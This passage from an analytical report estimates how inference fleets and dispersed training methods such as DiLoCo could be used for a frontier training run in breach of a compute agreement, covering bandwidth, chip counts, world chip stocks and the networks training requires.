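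Even then the sites have to synchronize, so one slow or broken site holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes that constraint. Each site trains at its own speed and sends fragments of its model to a central program. The program merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text, and continues without any failed sites.

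This could help with mixed chips, one of SpaceX's reported problems at Colossus 1. The team trained a small model on eight groups of Google TPUs from two generations. The slowest group was 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added artificial variation in speed. When the central program waited for all eight groups, the hardware did useful work 84 percent of the time. When it didn't wait, that rose to 100 percent, but the average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Waiting briefly for slower groups kept the hardware at 100 percent useful work and raised the score to 55.3.

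Sites can also join and leave during a run. In another test, four groups trained throughout and up to 12 more joined intermittently, to imitate a fleet with spare capacity at night. The run finished in 62 percent of the time the four groups alone would have needed, with the same total compute and about the same quality. DeepSeek's nightly switch gave researchers a few hours of spare machines. With this method, those hours could go toward one long training run, while customers still had the machines by day.

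### How long an update takes to send

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each number in the update takes 8 bits. Each site then has to send about 8 trillion bits per exchange, and receive as many. Suppose also that a training step takes 10 seconds. This table shows how long the transfer takes, and what share of the time the accelerators spend computing if they stop for every exchange:

| Link | Time to send | Exchange every step | Every 30 steps | Every 500 steps |
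|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 800 seconds | 1% | 27% | 86% |
| 1 Tbit/s | 8 seconds | 56% | 97% | over 99% |
| 100 Tbit/s | 0.08 seconds | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

At 10 Gbit/s, about the speed of a good business internet connection, ordinary training is impractical and basic DiLoCo is tolerable only with long gaps between exchanges. Streaming does better because the accelerators don't have to stop during an exchange. With the settings in Decoupled DiLoCo, a site sends one of 24 fragments at every step. For a trillion weights at 4 bits each and a 10-second step, that is 167 billion bits per step, or about 17 Gbit/s in each direction. A large data center should be able to get that much bandwidth without building anything.

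In the team's tests, rounding to 4 bits raised the model's error by only 0.09 percent compared with 16 bits, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

### The largest runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the internet as of March 2026. Participants who found each other through a blockchain network each contributed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. At most 20 took part at a time, and the average was 16.9. In each round, they trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds combining their updates. They used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounded to 2 bits. It keeps whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next update, which may be why 2 bits worked here and not in Google's tests.

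Google's largest reported run over real long-distance links is smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions.

Two other projects split the model itself: each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used mostly consumer GPUs whose owners could join or leave at any time. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes an early pretraining run of a model with 100 billion weights.

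| Run | Weights | Where it ran | Reported cost or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants, over the internet | 5.5% of the time lost to communication |
| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | Four US regions, links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines, over the internet | 63% of the efficiency of a data center with H100s |
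| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Single GPUs in 16 stages, over the internet | About 65% of data center speed |

All of these are far below the frontier. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the compute used in dispersed runs had been growing by a factor of about 20 a year, and that of the largest conventional runs by about five. At those rates dispersed training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that it will do so this decade, because it thinks small developers and volunteers won't be able to gather enough chips. It thinks the methods themselves would probably work at frontier scale.

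That obstacle doesn't apply to conversion, because a company with a large inference fleet already has the chips. It also has staff at every site, better network links than volunteers have at home, and no need to guard against saboteurs among the participants. So Epoch AI's analysis is more favorable to the third view than its conclusion suggests.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above two models of similar size trained in conventional data centers, K2 (65.5) and LLaMA-2-70B (65.6). On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, below K2 (82.9) and LLaMA-2-70B (84.3). But the three models were trained on different data, and LLaMA-2-70B on nearly twice as much as Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Better data could easily hide a loss of quality from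 dispersed training, and only a second run with the same model and data at one site could measure that loss.

The bandwidth figures for Covenant-72B also look wrong. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But at their rate of compression, one update is about 2 gigabytes, and a participant who downloads 19 of them within 70 seconds needs more than 4,000 megabits per second. The limits would roughly fit if they were in megabytes per second, so anyone using this run to estimate how little bandwidth is enough should probably multiply the stated speeds by eight.

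Google did make matched comparisons. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, once with ordinary data parallelism and once with eight separate groups. The two versions had nearly equal average scores, at 70.1 and 69.8 percent on text benchmarks and 58.7 and 58.8 percent on vision benchmarks. Avraham and colleagues also compared their run with a conventional one and came close to matching it. These results are the best controlled, but the runs are among the smallest. Google's took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so a frontier run on the scale of Grok 4 would be more than 10,000 times larger.

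### What more sites cost

Dispersed training gets less efficient as it uses more replicas, which are groups of accelerators that each train their own copy of the model between exchanges. This happens because the copies drift apart. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the updates from different groups are almost at right angles, so they partly cancel when averaged. The average of M equally long updates at right angles is only 1/√M as long as each update, or a quarter as long with 16 groups. The team partly corrected this by averaging the updates' lengths and directions separately. With 16 groups, this raised the average score on vision benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6, still short of the 37.6 it got with eight.

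*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) measured how DiLoCo's results change with model size and number of replicas. From its data, Epoch AI calculates that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, then:

compute needed = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of replicas) × compute needed at one site

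That gives 1.8 times as much compute for 20 replicas, 2.6 times for 128 and 6 times for 10,000.

The experiments with the most replicas suggest that this formula may be too favorable to DiLoCo. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 178 million weights on up to 128 replicas while holding total compute constant. With 128 replicas, DiLoCo's loss (its prediction error) was 16.5 percent higher than that of ordinary data parallelism. Their improved version, IsoLoCo, keeps a few directions from dominating the averaged update and reduced the gap to 9.7 percent.

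Those small percentages correspond to large differences in compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In Horoi and colleagues' ordinary runs, about eight times as much compute lowered the loss by only 9 percent. If that trend is extrapolated, DiLoCo with 128 replicas did about as well as an ordinary run with at most a twentieth of the compute, and IsoLoCo did about as well as one with a seventh to a ninth.

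The penalty should be lower for a frontier model. With 64 replicas, IsoLoCo's loss was 6.3 percent too high for the model with 178 million weights, but only 3.2 percent for one with 512 million. The bigger model also used a bigger batch, which probably explains part of the improvement. With 128 replicas, each copy of the small model processed only about 4,000 tokens per step, so its updates were very noisy. DeepSeek trained V3 with batches of up to 63 million tokens, which would give each of 128 replicas almost half a million tokens per step. But none of these studies tested anywhere near 128 replicas on a frontier-size model, and even small numbers of replicas don't always match ordinary training. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), ordinary data parallelism remained the best method for models with 600 million and 1.5 billion weights on one standard dataset of web text.

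Conversion therefore depends on how many replicas a fleet would need. If a site's internal network is good enough for training, the whole site can be one replica, whether it holds eight GPUs or 50,000. Twenty such sites would have about as many replicas as Covenant-72B, and Google has matched ordinary training with eight replicas. If the sites have no backend network, each rack might have to be a separate replica. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs in racks of 72 would then have almost 2,800 replicas.

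The hypothetical country described earlier could rewire its fleet in 120 days and finish a run in 90, for a total of 210. If it instead left the fleet at 20 well-connected sites, the run would take about 160 days by Epoch AI's estimate, or 170 if the sites also lost as much time to communication as Covenant-72B did. Either would be faster than rewiring if each site could start training within about a month. With 2,800 replicas, the run would take more than 420 days by the same formula, and rewiring would be much faster.

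Memory also limits the size of the model each site can train. The training state for a trillion weights takes about 14 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 175 H100s before they processed any text. A single server of eight B200s could train its own copy of Covenant-72B, but a model ten times larger needs many servers or a very large rack, with fast internal links. Splitting the model between sites, as Pluralis did, avoids this limit but reduces efficiency further.

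### Ordinary training over dedicated fiber

A company with enough fiber between its sites can run ordinary data parallelism across them, exchanging gradients after every step, without needing DiLoCo. The result is the same as training on a single cluster.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model has 72 trillion weights, and each batch of 1.1 billion tokens takes just under five seconds to process. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the sites to exchange gradients, so training would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site. Light travels the whole route in 24 milliseconds, so distance isn't a problem. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires 6 million gigabits per second between neighboring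 sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

The network would cost little compared with the data centers it connects. Epoch AI estimates $290 million for the fiber and its installation and $120 million for switches, against about $240 billion for the buildings and computing hardware. Even if the network cost ten times as much, it would add less than 2 percent to that $240 billion. Training a model with one trillion weights would require about 80 Tbit/s, which two pairs of fibers could carry on Epoch AI's assumptions.

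Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring data center buildings, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans to connect its AI data centers for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Its Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to draw several gigawatts, and another Fairwater site, in Atlanta, has about 300 times the training throughput of the network that trained Covenant-72B. Two sites of that size would make only two replicas, so Microsoft could also fall back on DiLoCo between them with little penalty.

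These examples make SpaceX's failure to link its sites in Memphis look more like a problem with that company's equipment and priorities than a general barrier. But they don't show that an inference fleet could be linked at short notice, because Google, Nvidia and Microsoft chose or built their connections for training. Epoch AI's network would have to go underground along major highways, and Epoch AI warns that permits across state lines would be complicated. A site could use this method where it stands only if enough fiber already ran to it. The owner would then mainly have to install optical equipment and switches at each end. Without enough fiber, the owner would have to dig to lay more, which takes many months, or use DiLoCo on the site's existing links.

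### Rollouts at scattered sites

Reinforcement learning is easier to split between sites. Inference sites generate rollouts, software scores them, and a core cluster uses the scored text to update the weights. The inference sites send text to the core, perhaps 100 kilobytes for a long attempt at a problem, and occasionally receive new weights, but they never exchange gradients with each other.

Sending the weights takes the longest. A trillion weights at 8 bits take 800 seconds to send over a 10 Gbit/s link, and the core may have updated the model by then. Developers handle this with asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, often two to five updates behind, according to Epoch AI. If the core updates the weights every five minutes, a site on such a link would run about three updates behind, within that range.

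The largest dispersed example that Epoch AI found in 2025 was INTELLECT-2, a project of the startup Prime Intellect. More than 800 machines generated rollouts for a model with 32 billion weights. They used 80 percent of the total compute, and the machines that did the training used the rest.

Rollouts take such a large share because decoding is limited by memory bandwidth, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Generating a token takes one forward pass, while asynchronous training on it takes another forward pass and a backward pass, which needs twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Rollouts therefore account for only a quarter of the arithmetic if the core trains on every token. But if accelerators reached 5 percent of their peak while generating and 40 percent while training, rollouts would take up 73 percent of the chip time. INTELLECT-2 raised the share further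 by discarding problems on which all the model's attempts scored the same, since the core could learn nothing from them.

How much of a whole frontier run could move to inference sites depends on two shares:

share of training at inference sites = reinforcement learning's share of training × rollouts' share of reinforcement learning

INTELLECT-2 suggests that inference sites could do about 80 percent of the computing for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's share of all training compute is much harder to estimate, because frontier developers publish little about how they divide their compute. In 2025, xAI used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs for Grok 4's reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a future 10-gigawatt cluster to go to rollouts and synthetic data (text that a model writes for training), but gives no percentage. Using the 80 percent figure, inference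 sites could do 8 percent of the whole job if reinforcement learning took 10 percent of the compute, 40 percent if it took 50 percent, and 72 percent if it took 90 percent.

### The core cluster and the starting model

Reinforcement learning can't replace pretraining, because the core has nothing to reinforce if a model almost never succeeds at a task. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model that could already reason step by step. A country that had to build its starting model from scratch would first need a full pretraining run, with all the network or replica problems that involves.

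An agreement that allowed inference would remove much of this difficulty, because the inference sites would already hold finished frontier models. If a prohibited model is defined as one at least as good as the best existing model, the owner of the best model only has to improve it to produce a prohibited one. We don't know how much improvement reinforcement learning can bring without new pretraining. INTELLECT-2 doesn't answer this question, because its model and its compute were both far below the frontier.

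The core cluster is also still necessary. It has to hold the full training state and synchronize gradients, so it needs the same chips, backend network and commissioning as any other training cluster. But it can be smaller, since at INTELLECT-2's ratio one accelerator in the core can train on the rollouts generated by four elsewhere. The ratio might be lower for other models and tasks, and Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a single location. Developers with a big enough cluster seem to prefer keeping everything together, but this is more a sign that one site is convenient than that dispersed sites are unworkable.

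So a country could use most of its fleet for training without converting it. If an agreement let it keep a research cluster of 20,000 accelerators, that cluster could train on rollouts generated by another 80,000 at ordinary inference sites, without rewiring those sites.

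## How many chips a frontier training run needs

A research cluster of 20,000 accelerators could be more than enough to train a frontier model or far too small, depending on how much computation the training run takes. The length of the run is its total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, each chip's peak FLOP per second, and utilization.

An accelerator's peak rate is higher for shorter numbers. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this rate to define an H100-equivalent. The H100's 16-bit rate is half that, about 990 trillion. Developers have traditionally done most training arithmetic in 16 bits, and the examples below use the 16-bit rate. A developer that could do a whole run in 8 bits at the same utilization would need half the time.

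Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and the cluster has 50,000 H100-equivalents at 35 percent utilization:

10²⁶ / (50,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days

Finishing in 30 days would take about 110,000 chips. The 35 percent figure is an assumption, slightly below the 40 percent or more that Tom's Hardware reported for Meta and Google. An owner who converted in a hurry might do much worse, so the table also shows 10 percent, close to the 11 percent reported for xAI's fleet.

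| Size of run | Utilization | Time on 50,000 chips | Chips for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 35% | 67 days | 110,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10% | 234 days | 390,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 35% | 1.8 years | 1.1 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10% | 6.4 years | 3.9 million |

Training time depends on the number of chips multiplied by their utilization, so extra chips can make up for low utilization. A poorly connected cluster of 175,000 chips at 10 percent utilization finishes a run in the same time as a well-connected cluster of 50,000 at 35 percent.

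An owner gains less from converting a fleet properly when the training run is small relative to the fleet. An owner of a million H100-equivalents could finish a 10²⁶ run in 12 days at 10 percent utilization. Raising utilization to 35 percent would save about eight days, so taking a month to improve the cabling first would delay the breakout. For a 10²⁷ run, the same improvement would save 84 days, which would justify the month of work.

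This has a limit, because a larger cluster has less time for each training step. At six FLOP per weight per token, 10²⁶ FLOP can train a model that uses 500 billion weights for each token on 33 trillion tokens. That takes about 530,000 steps with batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that DeepSeek used for V3. The cluster that takes 67 days has 11 seconds for each step, but the million chips that finish in 12 days have only two, which must also include the time to exchange gradients. Larger batches would mean fewer and longer steps, though beyond some size the extra text in a batch improves the model less and less. A huge fleet with a poor network might therefore not reach even 10 percent utilization.

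### What frontier runs use now

Developers rarely publish their training compute, and until December 2026 the best figures were outside estimates. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is plausible under the formula, since 200,000 H100s, the size of the cluster xAI used for part of the run, would take 84 days at 35 percent utilization. Grok 3, the previous model, was the first that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that around 30 models would be above that level by the start of 2027.

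Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, then gave a lower figure. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) mainly responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It also states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, adds that the total includes reinforcement learning, as Anthropic clarified on Twitter, and quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models used considerably less.

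"Most" allows exceptions, and those could be the models that matter here. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶. He assumes 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0, and guesses that a still larger model, whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's guesses, but Kaplan's statement doesn't contradict them.

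Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4's release in July 2025 would put the largest run in December 2026 near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 50 times Kaplan's bound. The two differ partly because the trend tracks how much compute the biggest spenders used, while Kaplan's bound reflects how much a skilled developer needed. Kaplan's bound is the better guide for breakout, since a violator wants the model and has no reason to use a record amount of compute.

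A reasonable target for late 2026 is therefore between 10²⁶ FLOP, for a model near the frontier, and perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for one that matches the best models. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would suit the next generation of models, or a developer whose methods are much worse than Anthropic's.

Someone who already owns finished models might need even fewer chips. INTELLECT-2 left open how much reinforcement learning can add without new pretraining, and Kaplan's data bear on that question. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3, which learned to reason step by step, scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its better pretraining result. The scores come from different test setups, so small gaps mean little. Some large gains have come without better pretraining,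 but the figures don't include the compute each gain took, so they can't be used to estimate how many chips are needed.

### The final run and the experiments before it

These totals cover only the training of the released model. Before that, a developer tests data mixtures, model designs and learning rates in many smaller runs, which together use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Epoch AI had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and it sees the same pattern at other developers.

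The final training run can be small compared with a developer's total computing capacity. OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later, an average of roughly 900,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate. Half of that average fleet, running all year at 35 percent utilization, would provide about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for 50 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Research workloads are uneven, so actual utilization may be lower, but even 10 percent would allow 14 such runs.

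A company violating an agreement could go straight to the final training run if it had a tested design when the agreement took effect. Otherwise it would also have to run experiments, which could easily take longer than the final run. But most experiments are small enough for an inference site to handle with little or no conversion, so the company could run them at scattered sites while electricians and network engineers prepared the main cluster.

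However, many improvements in training methods do little at small scale and a lot at large scale, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his hypothetical example, a method saves about 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A developer barred from large runs would have trouble finding such methods or checking that they still worked at full size. Its first large run after conversion would be partly an experiment, with a real chance of failing and having to be restarted.

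### The world's stock of AI chips

The total supply is far larger than 110,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so 12 to 16 million were probably running by then. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to November 2026. If the running stock grew at that rate through 2026, it is now between 31 and 42 million.

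For the five developers with the most compute, Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025. The last column applies the formula to each whole fleet, for a large run at poor utilization:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | 10²⁷ FLOP at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 67 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 74 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 98 days |
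| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 117 days |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 190 days |

None of these fleets is a single cluster, so the last column is a rough bound, not a prediction. It still shows how much inefficiency a frontier developer could tolerate. With a year-old fleet and utilization as low as xAI's, OpenAI would need a little over two months for a run twice the size of Grok 4's, if the chips could work together at all.

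The five together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, between 38 and 51 percent of what was running. Smaller developers and companies serving open-weight models use some of the rest, but much of it is used for other work. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Meta owned about a tenth, and in mid-2025 outside analysts thought that half of its chips were used to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Those recommendation systems are large neural networks that also run on GPUs. An agreement that counted only the chips behind chatbots would miss a substantial part of the convertible capacity.

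Nobody seems to have published a worldwide count of chips by use. OpenAI's even split is the best figure for a single large developer, while Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. McKinsey's power estimates for 2025 put inference at 47 percent of the combined total. That share of the chips now running would be 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. The true number may be lower because operators often move older chips to inference, and older chips do less arithmetic per watt.

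If the world's inference capacity is about 15 to 20 million chips, a 30-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need less than 1 percent of it at 35 percent utilization, and 2 to 3 percent at 10 percent utilization. A 30-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 6 to 7 percent at the higher utilization, and 20 to 26 percent at the lower. At the lower utilization, the larger run would take 3.9 million chips, more than any of the five developers was using at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that Google as a whole already owned 4 to 5 million, including those it rented out.

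The company that uses the chips often doesn't own them, which affects who could order a conversion. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that may add up to another quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI notes that a developer may not be able to move such capacity to research. A government could give orders to both the owner and the developer, but a developer acting alone would control only some of the chips that run its models.

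### The largest single sites

Many data centers are already big enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images and other records, and by mid-June 2026 at least 20 of them had more than 110,000 H100-equivalents each. They belong to Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Alibaba and others. Colossus 1, with 276,000 H100-equivalents, could finish the run in 12 days at 35 percent utilization.

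Meta's Prometheus was the largest site Epoch AI had observed, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in late May. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July, about what a 30-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and Meta plans a site of 3.7 million for early 2028.

To train a model of the kind Anthropic trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, an owner with one good site of this size wouldn't have to join it to any other. So the difficulty of joining distant sites, which SpaceX couldn't overcome in Memphis, matters less than it first appears to. Consolidation becomes necessary if the run is much larger, or if inspectors watch the big sites so closely that a violator has to use many small ones. It could also become necessary if a big site can't work as a single cluster. Epoch AI's totals measure computing power, not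 how much of each site shares a backend network.

### A shrinking target and growing fleets

Developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability as they find better methods. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 make pretraining about three times as efficient. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10²⁶ FLOP. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital. Progress in measured capabilities didn't speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why, so the faster fall in loss may overstate the gain.

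Better methods and larger fleets multiply each other:

yearly fall in the share of the fleet needed = gain in efficiency × growth of the fleet

With a threefold gain in efficiency and 2.6-fold growth, the share falls by a factor of 7.8 every year. For a model as good as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, trained in 30 days at 35 percent utilization, that gives:

| End of | FLOP needed | Chips for 30 days | World stock running | Share of stock |
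|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 110,000 | 36 million | 0.3% |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 37,000 | 95 million | 0.04% |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | 250 million | 0.005% |

The table assumes that the definition of a prohibited model stays fixed, as it would under an agreement that froze the frontier. Without a freeze, developers use efficiency gains to train better models instead of training the same models with less compute. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year while the world's fleet grew 2.6-fold, a frontier run's share of the fleet would roughly double each year. An agreement that stopped frontier training would therefore become easier to violate over time, unless it also limited fleets or research. backslashN has roughly this worry and calls Kaplan's figure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute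 the more dangerous capabilities take.

Fleet growth is the better established of the two trends, and it is fastest at the companies most able to train frontier models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. At 35 percent utilization, OpenAI's entire fleet would have taken 32 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2023 and two days at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

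The efficiency trend could slow under a freeze. Davidson's point about scale is a reason to doubt the table's later rows, because methods that triple efficiency at 10²⁶ FLOP may do less at 10²⁵, and a developer that can't make large runs will find fewer such methods. Even if efficiency stopped improving, fleet growth alone would cut the share needed from 0.3 percent to 0.05 percent by the end of 2028.

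## The network that training needs and what inference sites have

A frontier run may need less than 1 percent of the world's accelerators, but those accelerators have to exchange data fast enough to work as one machine. The required speed depends on how engineers divide the model among them.

### Four ways to divide the work

Under data parallelism, copies of the model exchange gradients once per step. Each copy also takes up many accelerators. At about 14 bytes per weight, the training state of a model with 671 billion weights, such as DeepSeek's V3 or R1, takes up 9.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 118 H100s. Engineers combine three methods to split each copy across accelerators.

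Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix among the accelerators. They have to add up their partial results several times in each layer, and none can continue until the sum arrives. In practice, this requires the scale-up network. In a rack of 72 GB300s, a recent Nvidia GPU, that network carries up to 1,800 gigabytes per second for each GPU, or 900 in each direction, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. The backend connection that NVIDIA lists for the same rack carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second per GPU in each direction, one-ninth as much.

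Pipeline parallelism gives each group of accelerators a few consecutive layers of the model, and each group passes its results to the next. These transfers are small enough for ordinary backend links. The main drawback is idle time while the pipeline fills and empties, which took 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step on DeepSeek's cluster, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across accelerators. In nearly every layer, V3 sends each token to eight chosen experts and one shared expert, then collects the results. If a rack is big enough to hold all the experts, this traffic stays on the scale-up network. Otherwise, some of it goes over the backend.

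| Method | What accelerators exchange | How often | Main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | Backend |
| Tensor | Partial results | Several times per layer | Scale-up |
| Pipeline | Results of a group of layers | Once per group | Backend |
| Expert | Token data, to and from experts | Twice per layer | Scale-up or backend |

DeepSeek trained V3 with 16 pipeline stages and spread each stage's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. A full set of experts therefore took 1,024 GPUs, and the cluster of 2,048 held two sets. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because the H800's scale-up links are less than half as fast as the H100's.

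Expert traffic probably made up most of the backend traffic in that run. Each token's data is about 7,000 numbers, which V3 sends out at one byte each and collects at two, for a total of 21 kilobytes per server. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. Over 61 layers, with similar traffic in the backward pass, that comes to as much as 10 megabytes per token. Each GPU's share of a 63-million-token batch would then generate up to 315 gigabytes of expert traffic per step, compared with 1.3 gigabytes for its share of the gradients at two bytes each.

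### Gradients compared with tokens

The usual argument that inference sites can't train compares gradients with text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work through it for DeepSeek-R1:

gradients per step = 671 billion weights × 2 bytes = 1.34 terabytes

A group of accelerators that holds one copy of the model sends that much and receives as much back. If a step takes 10 seconds, the average is 134 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference on a rack of 72 GPUs, they assume 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token:

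tokens = 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.4 megabytes per second

Training therefore needs about 93,000 times as much bandwidth as inference, and a small prototype also showed an enormous gap. The token rate is, if anything, generous. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports about 6,500 input tokens or 2,800 output tokens per second for each H100.

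The calculation depends more on its other assumptions, which are that a whole copy of the model fits inside the rack, that steps take 10 seconds, and that only text leaves the rack during inference. A GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory, so R1's training state fits. Ten seconds is also reasonable, since DeepSeek measured 19.9 seconds per step on its cluster and steps in the 67-day example run took 11 seconds. A cluster that used five times as many chips for the same batch would have steps of about two seconds and need five times the bandwidth per rack.

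Sharding means dividing the gradients, weights or optimizer records among accelerators. Within a rack, each GPU handles only its own part of the model, so the 1.34 terabytes are spread over 72 backend connections at 19 gigabytes each. Between racks, sharding can increase the total. In the common ring method, each rack sends partial sums around the ring and then passes on the finished sums, so it sends nearly twice the gradient volume, or 2.7 terabytes. If the racks also shard the weights among themselves to save memory, they have to collect weights during both the forward and backward passes, which raises the total to about three times the gradient volume.

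A slow network is more tolerable if the racks exchange gradients during the backward pass. That pass takes about two-thirds of a step, so a 10-second step can hide up to 6.7 seconds of communication.

Given these numbers, even a frontend network may be fast enough for training. Cisco (2026) publishes a reference design, or tested blueprint, for cloud companies that buy GB300 racks. Its frontend network provides 44 gigabits per second per GPU in clusters of up to 9,216 GPUs, and 22 in larger ones.

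| Network | Rate per GPU | Time for a rack to send 2.7 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Backend | 800 Gbit/s | 0.4 seconds |
| Frontend, up to 9,216 GPUs | 44 Gbit/s | 6.7 seconds |
| Frontend, larger clusters | 22 Gbit/s | 13 seconds |
| A link just wide enough for tokens | 0.00016 Gbit/s | 22 days |

The 44-gigabit network could just about complete the whole exchange during computation. The 22-gigabit one would add almost seven seconds to each step, so the run would take about two-thirds longer. These are best cases, because the frontend also carries stored data and real transfers rarely reach the rated speed. Still, leaving out the backend network wouldn't stop a site like this from training a model of R1's size unless the frontend were also far slower than Cisco's.

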